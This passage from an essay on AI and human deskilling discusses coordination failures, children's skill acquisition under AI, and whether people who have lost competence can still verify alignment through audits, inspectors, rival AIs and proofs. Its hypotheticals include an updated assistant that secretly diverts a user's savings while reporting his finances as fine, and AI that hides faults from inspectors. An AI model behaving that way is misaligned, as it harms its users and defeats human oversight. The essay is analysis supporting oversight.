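Russell considers this problem in his book *Human Compatible*, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, loyal only to his owner, Harriet. Even if Robbie never broke the law, he would jump queues and find countless other ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense. Russell concludes that Robbie must consider other people's preferences too. But "No one would buy" a robot that gave everyone's preferences equal weight, like the one Wiblin described leaving for Somalia. Russell suggests giving Harriet's preferences some extra weight, perhaps depending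 on how much she paid, and having society compensate her when it needs Robbie for something else.

In the town, self-interested buyers would prefer assistants loyal to them over assistants that weigh everyone equally. An assistant that weighed everyone equally would tell Marta to keep her skill, because it brings the town 11 units for an effort of 3. An assistant loyal to her would save her 1.99, so if she is self-interested, she will pay up to 1.99 more for it, and so will everyone else. Choosing a public-spirited assistant is itself a contribution to the common good, so people will be tempted to leave it to others. Russell's idea of compensation could solve this, and in the town it would cost about the same as the payment of 2 for passing the test.

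Hanson thinks Russell exaggerates the problem. He argues that if nearly everyone has a robot, the other robots will watch for theft and queue-jumping and work together to discourage them, so robot servants will cause no more cheating than human ones. This is plausible for queues, whose rules everyone knows. But Marta breaks no rule when she lets a skill lapse. Other people's assistants would have nothing to enforce until the town agreed that residents owed it to each other to keep some skills.

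A single AI for the whole town would avoid the bargaining, and in the original example its job would be easy, because everyone prefers 8 to 0. The job gets much harder once people differ. The AI has to weigh one person's dislike of practice against slightly more security for a thousand others, and it can't measure either in units that everyone accepts. If the town needs only 50 people who can run the pumps, the AI also has to choose the 50. It could ask for volunteers or draw lots, but it couldn't give every resident their first choice, which is for somebody else to do it.

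Having everybody use one AI may also harm people's knowledge. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared local AI systems, trained on nearby or specialised information, with one global system. In their model, replacing the local systems with the global one worsened people's learning in at least one respect. The model is about pooling information, not conflicting wishes, but it is another reason to be wary of a single shared AI.

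### Alignment or coordination

If the residents were self-interested and every assistant faithfully served its own user, the town collapsed because its residents failed to coordinate, even though their assistants were aligned. Better training wouldn't have helped, because the assistants had already learned what their users wanted. A developer that made its assistant more public-spirited would have lost customers to one that didn't. Legislators, professional bodies and the residents themselves could have prevented the collapse.

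If the residents cared about each other enough to make practice worthwhile, and the assistants ignored this, the collapse was an ordinary failure of alignment. Developers should fix it by training assistants to count what users want for other people as well as for themselves. In the basic version of the town, responsibility falls on developers if residents give each other's gains a weight above about 0.2, and on legislators if the weight is lower. Nobody knows what weight people would give to strangers' gains on reflection, or how much it would vary between skills.

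Some people, including Kulveit and colleagues, apply the word "alignment" to whole societies. They would call the town's economy misaligned even if every AI in it was aligned with its user. That usage is reasonable, but it can give the impression that AI researchers should be the ones to solve the problem. When the journalist Maciej Chojnowski asked Russell who was responsible for making AI compatible with human beings, Russell first named scientists and engineers, who must invent the technology and develop provably safe designs, and then regulators and standards organisations. In the town, the engineers have finished their part. Russell has also written that AI needs something like the city planning that guides architects and engineers, and that the market is unlikely to sort out different systems on its own, partly because they affect people who didn't choose them.

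An assistant that serves one person can still help with this. Marta can consistently want to drop the skill under present rules, which saves her 1.99, and want a law that pays everyone to keep it, which would bring her 8. If she asks what would be best for her, a good assistant could tell her both. It would be more troubling if the assistants urged everyone to support the law without being asked, since a company whose product talks to most of the electorate could then decide many votes.

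## How children raised with AI would acquire skills

The adults in that town already knew how to run the pumps and only had to decide whether to stay in practice. Marta's son is seven and hasn't learned any such skills yet. He wants the assistant to do his sums, and if it served his immediate preferences, it would keep doing them until he left school.

An assistant can't rely much on a child's reflective preferences, because he hardly has any yet. It could try to predict what he will want as an adult, but that depends on how he grows up. If he struggles through arithmetic, he will probably be glad he did, and if he never learns it, he will probably not miss it.

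Children also raise problems for the other positions. People who call it paternalistic to protect competence are usually thinking of adults, and Mill explicitly excluded children from his principle. People who think losing competence is harmless can point to Marta's neighbour, who gave up his skills after a year's thought, but a child who never had the skills made no such choice. People who fear enfeeblement have to show that the damage passes from one generation to the next, and no experiment has tested this.

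### Copying the best

The best-known model of how skills pass between generations comes from an anthropologist, Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most of them fall short, because a complicated skill is hard to pick up by watching and listening. A few end up better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. Average skill changes in each generation by

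$$-a + b(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here *a* is how far a typical learner falls short, *b* is how widely learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of learners. The logarithm appears because the best of *N* learners beats the average by about *b* times ln *N*. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided curve Henrich uses for the results.

Skill holds steady when the losses from bad copying exactly cancel the gains from having many people try, which happens at

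$$N = e^{a/b - 0.577}$$

If *a* is 8 and *b* is 1, the break-even number is about 1,670 learners. With 5,000 learners, the average rises by 1.09 per generation, and with 1,000 it falls by 0.52. For an easier skill, with *a* at 5, the break-even number is about 83, so 1,000 learners would keep improving at it. So when the number of learners drops, the hardest skills decline first.

### What happened in Tasmania

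Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Older Tasmanian sites contain bone tools, but sites from the last 3,500 years or so don't. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, got slightly better over the same period. Henrich thinks the islanders probably also lost warm clothing, nets and barbed spears, or never developed them. He estimates that the island had 4,000 inhabitants, of whom only 800 to 1,000 would have been adults learning any one skill.

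Fish bones also disappear from the sites about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted when offered fish. If Tasmanians had once fished, their descendants had come to dislike a food they no longer knew how to catch, rather like Elster's fox, which disdained the grapes it couldn't reach. But Henrich notes a rival theory that the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished.

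Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the history and the model. They argue that bone points are the only artefact we know Tasmanians stopped making, and that these could easily be made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. They also argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best person available, and that the link between population size and skill disappears if everyone learns only from their parents. Of the eight studies they found that tested population size alongside another explanation for cultural complexity, six found no effect of population size.

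Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people typically learn from their parents first and then copy somebody more successful. If even a small share of learners do this, change is slower but the break-even number stays the same. They add that the relevant number is how many people are in contact with one another, which a census of a single group doesn't measure. They also say that laboratory experiments with groups of different sizes support the theory. They leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and say that little depends on it. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still calls the hypothesis "prominent yet highly debated".

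The criticism that matters most for children raised with AI comes from Vaesen and colleagues, who point out that skill depends heavily on how long people practise. A population that loses its most gifted members can therefore make up for it by practising more. That helps people on small islands, but it doesn't help a child whose AI assistant does the tasks they would otherwise practise.

### What AI changes

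Henrich wasn't writing about AI, and nobody has measured *a* and *b* for a modern skill, so applying his model here is only an illustration. AI could reduce *N* because fewer children would learn a given skill. This hardly matters for common skills. If a million children now learn to write essays and *a*/*b* is 8, more than 99.8% of them would have to stop before the skill began to fade. The danger is greater for rare, hard skills. If *a*/*b* is 12, the break-even number is about 91,000, and many specialised trades already have fewer learners than that. These trades still survive, perhaps because manuals, schools and long apprenticeships make copying much more accurate than it was in Tasmania.

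AI could also change *a* and *b*. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, adapted Henrich's model to compare people who take suggestions from AI but do the work themselves with people who let it do most of the work. They assume that both uses bring learners closer to the best and make their results more alike. In their main comparison, taking suggestions cuts *a* by 20% and *b* by 5%, and letting AI do the work cuts both by half. With *a* at 8 and *b* at 1 to begin with, average skill then changes per generation as follows:

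| How people use AI | With 5,000 learners | With 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +1.09 | −0.52 |
| For suggestions | +2.24 | +0.71 |
| To do most of the work | +0.55 | −0.26 |

Using AI for suggestions turns a decline in skill into growth, even with only 1,000 learners. Letting AI do the work halves the rate at which skill grows or declines, so a society with plenty of learners improves more slowly than it would have without AI. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, people who let AI do the work are ahead at first, and those who use it for suggestions overtake them after 18 generations. But people copy whoever is doing well now, so letting AI do the work spreads, unless groups keep largely to themselves and the more inventive groups outcompete the others.

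This model measures the quality of people's work when they use AI, so it doesn't show what children could do without it. Its results also depend on AI making everyone's work more alike. That fairly describes current chatbots, but a perfectly aligned AI could give each child different advice.

More importantly, AI could replace the person everyone copies. Skill keeps falling in Henrich's model because each generation learns from a best performer who is worse than the last. If every child can learn from an AI that never gets worse, a generation that learns badly doesn't lower the standard for the next. With *a* at 8 and *b* at 1, the average child in every generation would end up about 7.4 units below the AI. Competence could still be low, but it would stop falling as long as enough children tried to learn from the AI instead of just using it.

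Whether a child tries may depend on how much he can already do. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a single learner. In the model, learners who start above a certain skill level become competent and rely less on AI, while those who start below it become dependent. A more capable AI makes more learners dependent. It also lengthens the period in which they seem to be doing better than they would have without it, so a parent comparing homework would be slower to notice a problem. A child starts with no skill, unlike most adults who learned their trade before AI.

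### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An AI can only teach what it knows, and people have never written down some of what they know. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but can't fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) counts both knowledge and technique as parts of a skill, and shows that either can limit its transmission. An AI trained on every manual could largely remove the limit on knowledge, but a child who has been told how to hold a violin bow still has to practise for years to acquire the technique.

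A nuclear weapons programme shows how hard it can be to recover a process from documents. In 2000 the United States planned to refurbish a type of warhead containing a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Auditors working for Congress reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the material came out wrong. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity in the original ingredients. Modern cleaning methods removed the impurity, and the original workers hadn't known it was needed.

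Fogbank is a warning against letting a process lapse on the assumption that the files are complete, though the engineers did recover it after some years and tens of millions of dollars. An AI that had run the old plant could have logged every delivery of ingredients and would never have retired. If AI takes over a process while it is still running, the process can continue without any people who understand it. People might lose the ability to do it themselves, and they could rebuild that ability only by practising.

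### What children do with AI, and what schools allow

Many children already use AI often. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about two-thirds of American teenagers used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. In a 2024 survey, 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share of the year before. These figures don't distinguish pupils who ask why an answer is wrong from pupils who copy it, and school trials have found that this difference has a large effect on how much pupils learn. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concludes in its *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that handing tasks over to it improves performance without real gains in learning.

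Researchers know less about very young children. Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a talking machine, with or without questions during the story. The machine's questions helped them understand the story about as well as a person's did. This is encouraging for machines that ask questions, but the study used only one story, and the effects of growing up with such machines could be different.

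Enfeeblement also includes losing the will to act. Jane Barker and colleagues reported in 2014 that six- and seven-year-olds who spent more time in activities they organised themselves did better on a test of pursuing a goal without prompting. If organising their own time caused the better results, an AI assistant that plans a child's afternoons could do harm even if it never helps with homework. But the study covered only 70 children and relied on parents' accounts of how they spent their time, and parents may give more freedom to children who already manage themselves well.

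Some education authorities decided in 2026 not to wait for better evidence:

| Place | Younger pupils | Older pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Near-total ban in elementary school | Restricted use |
| New York City | No generative AI through eighth grade, for one year | Lessons about AI, and supervised trials in some high schools |
| Los Angeles | Blocked on pupils' school devices | Also blocked while the district writes a policy |
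| Russia (guidance) | No use in grades 1 to 4 | Searching, explanations and testing ideas in grades 5 to 9, then research projects |

Norway's prime minister said that young pupils who rely on AI risk skipping essential steps in their development (The News International, *Norway considering ban on AI use in elementary schools*, 2026). New York's moratorium on AI in elementary and middle schools affects nearly 600,000 pupils (Klein, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*, 2026). Teachers there can still plan lessons with AI but can't use it to grade assignments (Haag, *AI largely to be banned in NYC elementary and middle schools*). At least 37 American states have issued guidance, though nobody agrees on what "AI literacy" means or how to teach it (The Korea Times, *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC*, 2026). In Britain, a minister said in November that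 schools shouldn't use AI chatbots (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026).

Most of these rules keep AI away from beginners and allow more of it later, which would make sense if children need a certain amount of skill before they can benefit from AI. The Russian guidance comes closest to sorting tasks by their purpose. According to 76.ru's *Школьникам запретили пользоваться нейросетями, но не всем* (2026), pupils can't use AI in formal assessments, and teachers may restrict it in work meant to develop creative thinking, analysis or argument.

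But a school's rules cover only part of a child's day. Marta's son can do without AI until three and then have it write his homework. A school could set less homework or mark only what pupils write in class.

### Who decides what a child must learn

Hardly anyone thinks a teacher wrongs a seven-year-old by making him do his own subtraction, even if he would rather not. Joel Feinberg, who defended soft paternalism towards adults, argued that a child has a "right to an open future", meaning that adults hold some of his choices in trust and should not close them off before he is old enough to make them. On this view, Marta should make sure her son learns arithmetic. At eighteen he can stop using it if he likes, but he can't simply start work as an engineer if he never learned it.

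This argument is stronger for some skills than for others. Deaf children who don't meet a sign language until late childhood seldom become fully fluent in any language, but adults in literacy campaigns have learned to read, and Marta learned bookkeeping at twenty-five. An AI tutor might make late starts easier still. If the aim is to keep the future open, schools should prioritize the skills that are hardest to learn later and those that other skills depend on. Language, reading and numeracy would qualify, but bookkeeping probably wouldn't. Getting used to effort would also qualify if it is hard to acquire later.

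Opponents of compulsory effort can accept all this and still ask who should choose the rest of the curriculum. Today's adults were educated in a world without capable AI, and they may value long division only because they had to learn it. Schools kept teaching boys Latin for centuries after most of them had stopped needing it. Children also can't spend an hour of long division on music or with friends, so every curriculum closes off some of their possible futures too.

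The question gets harder in the next generation, because parents have the authority to decide how an assistant treats their children. Suppose that Marta comes to care little about competence after ten years with her assistant, and she sets her son's assistant to do whatever he asks. The AI is aligned with his parent if it obeys her, and overruling her would mean taking over his upbringing. Voters like Marta would also choose the politicians who run the schools. Adults can therefore protect children's competence only while enough of them still value it, and children brought up without it are less likely to value it when they become parents.

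Wiblin asked listeners of 80,000 Hours how children who never expect to need a job would become "sharp and informed enough" to work out what they want AI to do. This suggests a modest curriculum that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in subjects. Children would learn enough about the world, and get enough practice at choosing, to direct their own assistants and to decide as adults whether to learn more.

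The philosopher Sasha Mudd argues in Prospect that learning is valuable apart from anything it produces, because it teaches people to tolerate frustration, weigh evidence and examine their own prejudices. If she is right, schools should make children work hard at difficult subjects even if AI will always be better at them. Her argument suggests that the choice of subjects may not matter much. However, psychologists since Edward Thorndike, a century ago, have mostly found that practice in one subject does little for performance in an unrelated one, so a child who learns patience from playing the violin may still be impatient when reading a contract.

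### What it would take to find out

To learn whether AI is stopping children from acquiring skills, researchers would have to follow large groups of children from before they start school until adulthood, testing them without AI every year or two. The tests would need to cover reading and numeracy, but also skills such as planning a project and spotting a bad argument. The closest existing data are the Codeforces records in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, which link years of practice to results without AI. But those users chose to take up competitive programming, so their results may not apply to children learning subjects they didn't choose, such as arithmetic.

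Researchers would need logs of how children use AI, since finished homework doesn't show whether the child or the AI did the thinking. They would also have to allow for trends that began before children used AI. South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026) notes that Norway banned smartphones in schools in 2024 after a broad decline in test scores. Norway's scores had already dropped sharply in the international PISA tests of spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have caused that fall.

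The new school rules may help researchers measure how AI affects children's skills. Pupils on either side of New York's cut-off are nearly the same age, and similar cities have different rules, so researchers can compare children who differ mainly in how much AI their schools allow. But a one-year moratorium is too short to show much, and if pupils use AI freely at home, the comparison will understate AI's effects.

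To test for Henrich's kind of decline, researchers would also have to see what happens when the first children raised with AI become the teachers. They could ask eighteen-year-olds from each group to teach a skill to younger children, and measure how far the pupils fall short of their teachers and how much their results vary. That would give rough values for *a* and *b* without waiting for anyone to have children. The full answer will take longer, because a child who was six in 2026 and becomes a parent at thirty won't send a son or daughter to school until 2056. By then there may be no children learning without AI, so researchers would have to collect comparison data from such children now.

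## Whether people without competence can tell that AI remains aligned

Suppose Marta's son never learns to keep accounts, and by 2056 hardly anyone else can either. His AI assistant has always done what he would want on reflection. Then another company buys the developer and releases a new version that moves a little of his savings each month into the company's own funds, which charge slightly higher fees. The new version still files his tax returns on time and tells him his finances are in good order. He would have to be able to read his own accounts to discover the change.

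A philosopher can stipulate that an AI is perfectly aligned, but people who live with one have to find out whether it is. This causes trouble for anyone who thinks that losing competence is harmless while AI is aligned:

1. People can reasonably rely on AI for everything only if they have good reason to believe that it is still aligned.
2. AI systems and their owners change, so people need fresh evidence from time to time.
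3. Getting that evidence takes people who can judge the AI's work.
4. Enfeeblement removes those people.
5. So an enfeebled society has no good reason to believe that its AI is still aligned.

If this is right, Marta's neighbour can't justify giving up his skills just by saying that his AI is aligned, because once enough people have given up theirs, nobody can tell whether it is. Marta's skills are useless as insurance only if she can be certain that her assistant will never fail, and she would need someone who can check to give her a reason to be certain.

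### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an AI has developed a fault and ten reviewers examine its work independently. If each has a 20% chance of catching the fault, the chance that all ten miss it is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If the reviewers are so out of practice that each has only a 2% chance, it rises to

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

A society could compensate by hiring more reviewers, but it would need about 110 rusty reviewers to do as well as ten competent ones.

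People also need to know how much to conclude when the reviewers find nothing. Suppose that before the audits there is a 10% chance that the AI has a fault, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. After ten clean audits by competent reviewers, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.107}{0.1 \times 0.107 + 0.9} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1%. After ten clean audits by rusty reviewers it is still about 8%. Both societies have ten certificates saying that the AI is fine, but the second has learned almost nothing from them.

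These calculations assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how safeguards on AI could fail, warns that checks may all fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. For example, if all ten reviewers learned accounting from the same AI, there might be faults that none of them knows to look for. If 30% of faults are like that, even the competent reviewers miss a fault 38% of the time, and extra audits cannot bring this below 30%.

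A long record of good service is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. An AI with a 6% chance of going wrong each year would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through fifty years without a failure. The record also includes only the failures people noticed, and most of it comes from versions of the AI no longer in use.

### The job that automation leaves behind

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to the operators of industrial plants when computers take over most of the work. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, who usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

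Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An industrial plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. To keep operators alert, managers sometimes make them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until the system can no longer compensate.

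Taking over from automation is also hard. Operators who no longer control the plant by hand lose their sense of timing and forget how the plant behaves because they seldom use that knowledge. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Over generations, the problem may shift from deskilling to non-acquisition. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills.

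Bainbridge's most relevant point for AI is that a company that installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator can't sensibly ask the operator to check whether those decisions are right. At best, the operator can say whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and checking gets harder as machines take over more of the decisions.

She recommended that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on simulators if they can't. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in general problem-solving. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. A finance director would be hard to persuade of this after ten years without an incident. Operators may be easier to persuade to practise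 manual control, since at one plant she knew of, they switched to it on the night shift unless managers were present.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on earlier studies, and it is about industrial processes, not AI. But after the Polish doctors started using AI, they found fewer growths without it than they had before. If AI caused the decline, this may be a recent example of the same problem.

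### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and fell 38,000 feet into the sea, according to Reuters' *Rio-Paris crash probe finds pilots ignored warnings* (2011). All 228 people on board died. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the pilots never mentioned it. Air France initially said the alarm had malfunctioned, according to the broadcaster DW.

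France's accident investigators, BEA (2012), concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall and so didn't make the control inputs that could have saved the plane. The reasons they listed included the shock of the situation, the lack of a clear display showing that the speed readings disagreed, and the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Lost skill is therefore at most part of the explanation, and the pilots may never have had this skill.

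Regulators were already worried that automation was weakening pilots' manual flying skills. The US Federal Aviation Administration analysed flight data and found an increase in manual handling errors. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned that constant use of the autopilot could make pilots slower to recover a plane in trouble, and encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand when they weren't busy. Europe's regulator, EASA (2013), reported that some airlines required full automation for almost the whole flight, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

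The FAA also issued a rule in 2013 requiring airlines to train pilots in manual flying and monitoring, but gave them until 2019 to comply. By 2016 the agency had not evaluated whether pilots were spending more time flying by hand. Its current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends ways for airlines to include manual flying in their procedures and training.

Catching a misaligned AI would depend more on recognising that something is wrong than on manual skill. FAA training material cites a NASA study which concluded that pilots' mental skills, such as recognising failures, erode quickly without practice.

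The FAA says autopilot has made flying safer, and the risk that pilots lose their skills is not a reason to remove it. But airline pilots are among the easiest people to keep competent, because they belong to a small profession, the law requires them to practise, and they could die in a crash. Someone who relies on AI to manage his savings has no licence to lose and no examiner to test him, and he may never find out if his savings shrink a little each year.

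### Noticing, understanding and acting

The crew of Flight 447 had a working plane and 54 seconds of continuous warning, but didn't understand what was happening. People who depend on AI could fail to notice a problem, to understand it, or to manage without the AI. Suppose a hospital's AI starts to favour a cheaper and less effective drug. A nurse might notice that patients are recovering more slowly. Someone who knows medicine then has to work out why, and the hospital has to be able to treat patients without the AI while its developer fixes the problem.

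If people notice half of such faults, understand a fifth of those they notice, and can act on half of those they understand, they correct

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

or 5% of them. A perfect alarm would raise this only to 10%, because people would still fail to understand most of the faults. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that intervention needn't always wait for an explanation, since an automatic limit can stop an AI on the strength of a warning sign. That helps a lot, provided people can manage while the AI is off.

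This is why Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation must stay reversible in practice, not just formally. An organisation can have full legal authority over its AI and easy access to the off switch, but no other way to keep essential services running. Marta's town could legally shut down the AI that runs its water pumps, but then it would have no water. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, people who retain the expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. They don't estimate how likely any failure is.

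The town could test itself by running the pumps without AI for one weekend a year. This would show whether people can run the pumps themselves, but not whether they would notice a fault in the AI's work, because everyone would know the AI was off. To test that, somebody could plant mistakes in copies of the AI's work and count how many the reviewers found. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone makes it fail more often to keep them alert, and using copies would avoid this problem. But planted mistakes are a poor guide to how well reviewers would do against an AI that hides its faults. Critch and Krueger consider such deception an important way for misalignment to go unrecognised.

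The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI, in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law may give employers a reason to keep some staff practising the work. But if nobody has learned the work, employers can only appoint overseers who approve whatever appears on the screen. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, approval becomes largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some way of changing the result.

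### Asking AI to check AI

Marta's son could ask a second AI, from a rival company, to check the first one's work. The half-hour limit on human attention wouldn't apply to it. Besides giving him a verdict, it could show him the monthly transfers in his bank records and explain what the higher fees will have cost him by the time he is seventy. He might easily follow the explanation, even though he would never have found the transfers himself. Researchers are developing methods of this kind, in which AI systems criticise each other's work so that a less capable person can judge it.

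The second AI can make him much safer, even though he now has to trust it too. If each AI has a 5% chance of being misaligned and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are misaligned is only 0.25%. If four of those five percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in training data that both companies bought, the chance is about 4%, and the second AI hardly helps. Somebody has to understand how the companies build their systems to know which figure is closer to the truth.

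Someone who uses one AI to check another has to decide what to do when the two disagree. He knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. If he can still follow an argument and look at the evidence, he may be able to work it out. If he can't, he will probably believe whichever AI sounds more convincing. So AI can greatly reduce how much people need to know in order to check it, but they still need to know something.

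### Checking without being able to do

Checking is often much easier than doing. Finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply a proposed pair and see whether it is right. People who can't cook can still tell when their dinner is burnt. Perhaps a population could lose nearly all its practical skills and still judge AI's work well enough to keep it honest.

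Judging AI by its results works when faults are visible in them, but many aren't. A tax return that leaves out an allowance looks as tidy as a correct one, and finding the omission means going through the finances almost as if preparing the return from scratch. A bad pension plan may look fine for forty years. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

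People also learn to judge work largely by doing it. The programmers who learned a new tool with AI help fell furthest behind on questions about finding bugs, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. Developers could make checking easier by having AI work in steps that people can follow. Bainbridge thought this was necessary wherever people must check a computer's decisions in detail, even if it made the computer less efficient. But a company that slowed its AI this way would have to compete with faster rivals.

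### A small corps of inspectors

Not everyone has to be able to check, because inspectors can take samples. Suppose an AI mishandles one tax return in every thousand, and an inspector who looks at a faulty return has a 20% chance of spotting the fault. If inspectors check 20,000 returns chosen at random, the chance that they miss the problem entirely is

$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.2)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.02$$

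An inspector who checks ten tax returns a day could check 2,000 a year, so ten inspectors could watch over a whole country's returns. Even if every important field needed a hundred times as many, a rich society could easily pay for them. It would have to give them real work to practise on and recruit them from people who grew up with AI, but these problems look manageable.

Abuse of power is a more serious problem. If only a few thousand people can tell whether AI is aligned, everyone else has to take their word for it. A government or an AI company could bribe or threaten these inspectors, or the inspectors could falsely declare an AI faulty to take control of it themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrating AI capabilities nor spreading them widely is safe in itself, and that much depends on whether those in charge are accountable and others can contest their decisions.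 The same seems true of inspectors. Having rival teams in different countries would help. Publishing their methods would also help, but only if enough outsiders could understand them.

Inspectors are also better at checking some kinds of alignment than others. They can tell whether a tax return is correct without meeting the taxpayer. But to find out whether an assistant still does what Marta's son would want on reflection, they would have to ask him, and his answer is useful only if he can still reflect. A society that hires specialists to preserve its technical skills therefore still needs members who can work out for themselves what they want.

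### Proofs that do not decay

If somebody proves mathematically that a program can never take a certain kind of action, the proof will still be valid in three hundred years. People wouldn't need to read all of it, because a short program can check a very long proof, and a few experts can understand the short program completely. This is part of the appeal of the provably safe designs that Russell wants engineers to develop.

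But a proof covers only one program, so after every update somebody would need a new proof and would have to confirm that the machines were running the program it described. Somebody must also decide what to prove. "It never sends money to an account the owner hasn't approved" is fairly easy to state precisely, but nobody knows how to do the same for "it does what people would want on reflection". Carroll and colleagues compared formal definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change and found serious flaws in all of them.

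People three centuries later would still need to understand what the proof showed, or they couldn't tell whether it covered the danger they were worried about. That might mean learning a few pages of mathematics, which is far less than they would need to learn to run a civilization without AI.

### Being aligned and being known to be aligned

All these replies still rely on some human competence, but much less than people have today. A society with independent AI checkers, well-trained inspectors and proofs where possible could forget how to do its own bookkeeping and still have good reason to trust its AI. The argument therefore supports keeping only the skills needed to check AI and to manage for a while without it, along with enough general judgment in everyone else to follow a dispute between experts.

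The argument is an objection to assuming perfect alignment when deciding how to live, not to perfect alignment itself. If an AI is aligned and always will be, nobody is harmed by being unable to verify it, and Marta's son is as well off as if he could read his accounts. But people who give up their competence because they believe AI is aligned will soon be unable to test that belief.

People without competence can have good reason to trust that AI remains aligned, even if they can't be certain. Airline passengers reasonably trust an engine they have never inspected, because mechanics inspect it and investigators publish what they find after a crash. Marta's neighbour can defend his dependence in the same way, as long as enough other people can still check the AI. His defence gets weaker as more people follow his example, because fewer are left who can check.

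An AI that served people's reflective preferences would presumably encourage them to keep some people skilled at inspecting AI, since most would want to be able to tell if something worse had replaced it. But this advice wouldn't prove that the AI was aligned, because a misaligned AI that could fool the inspectors might give the same advice.
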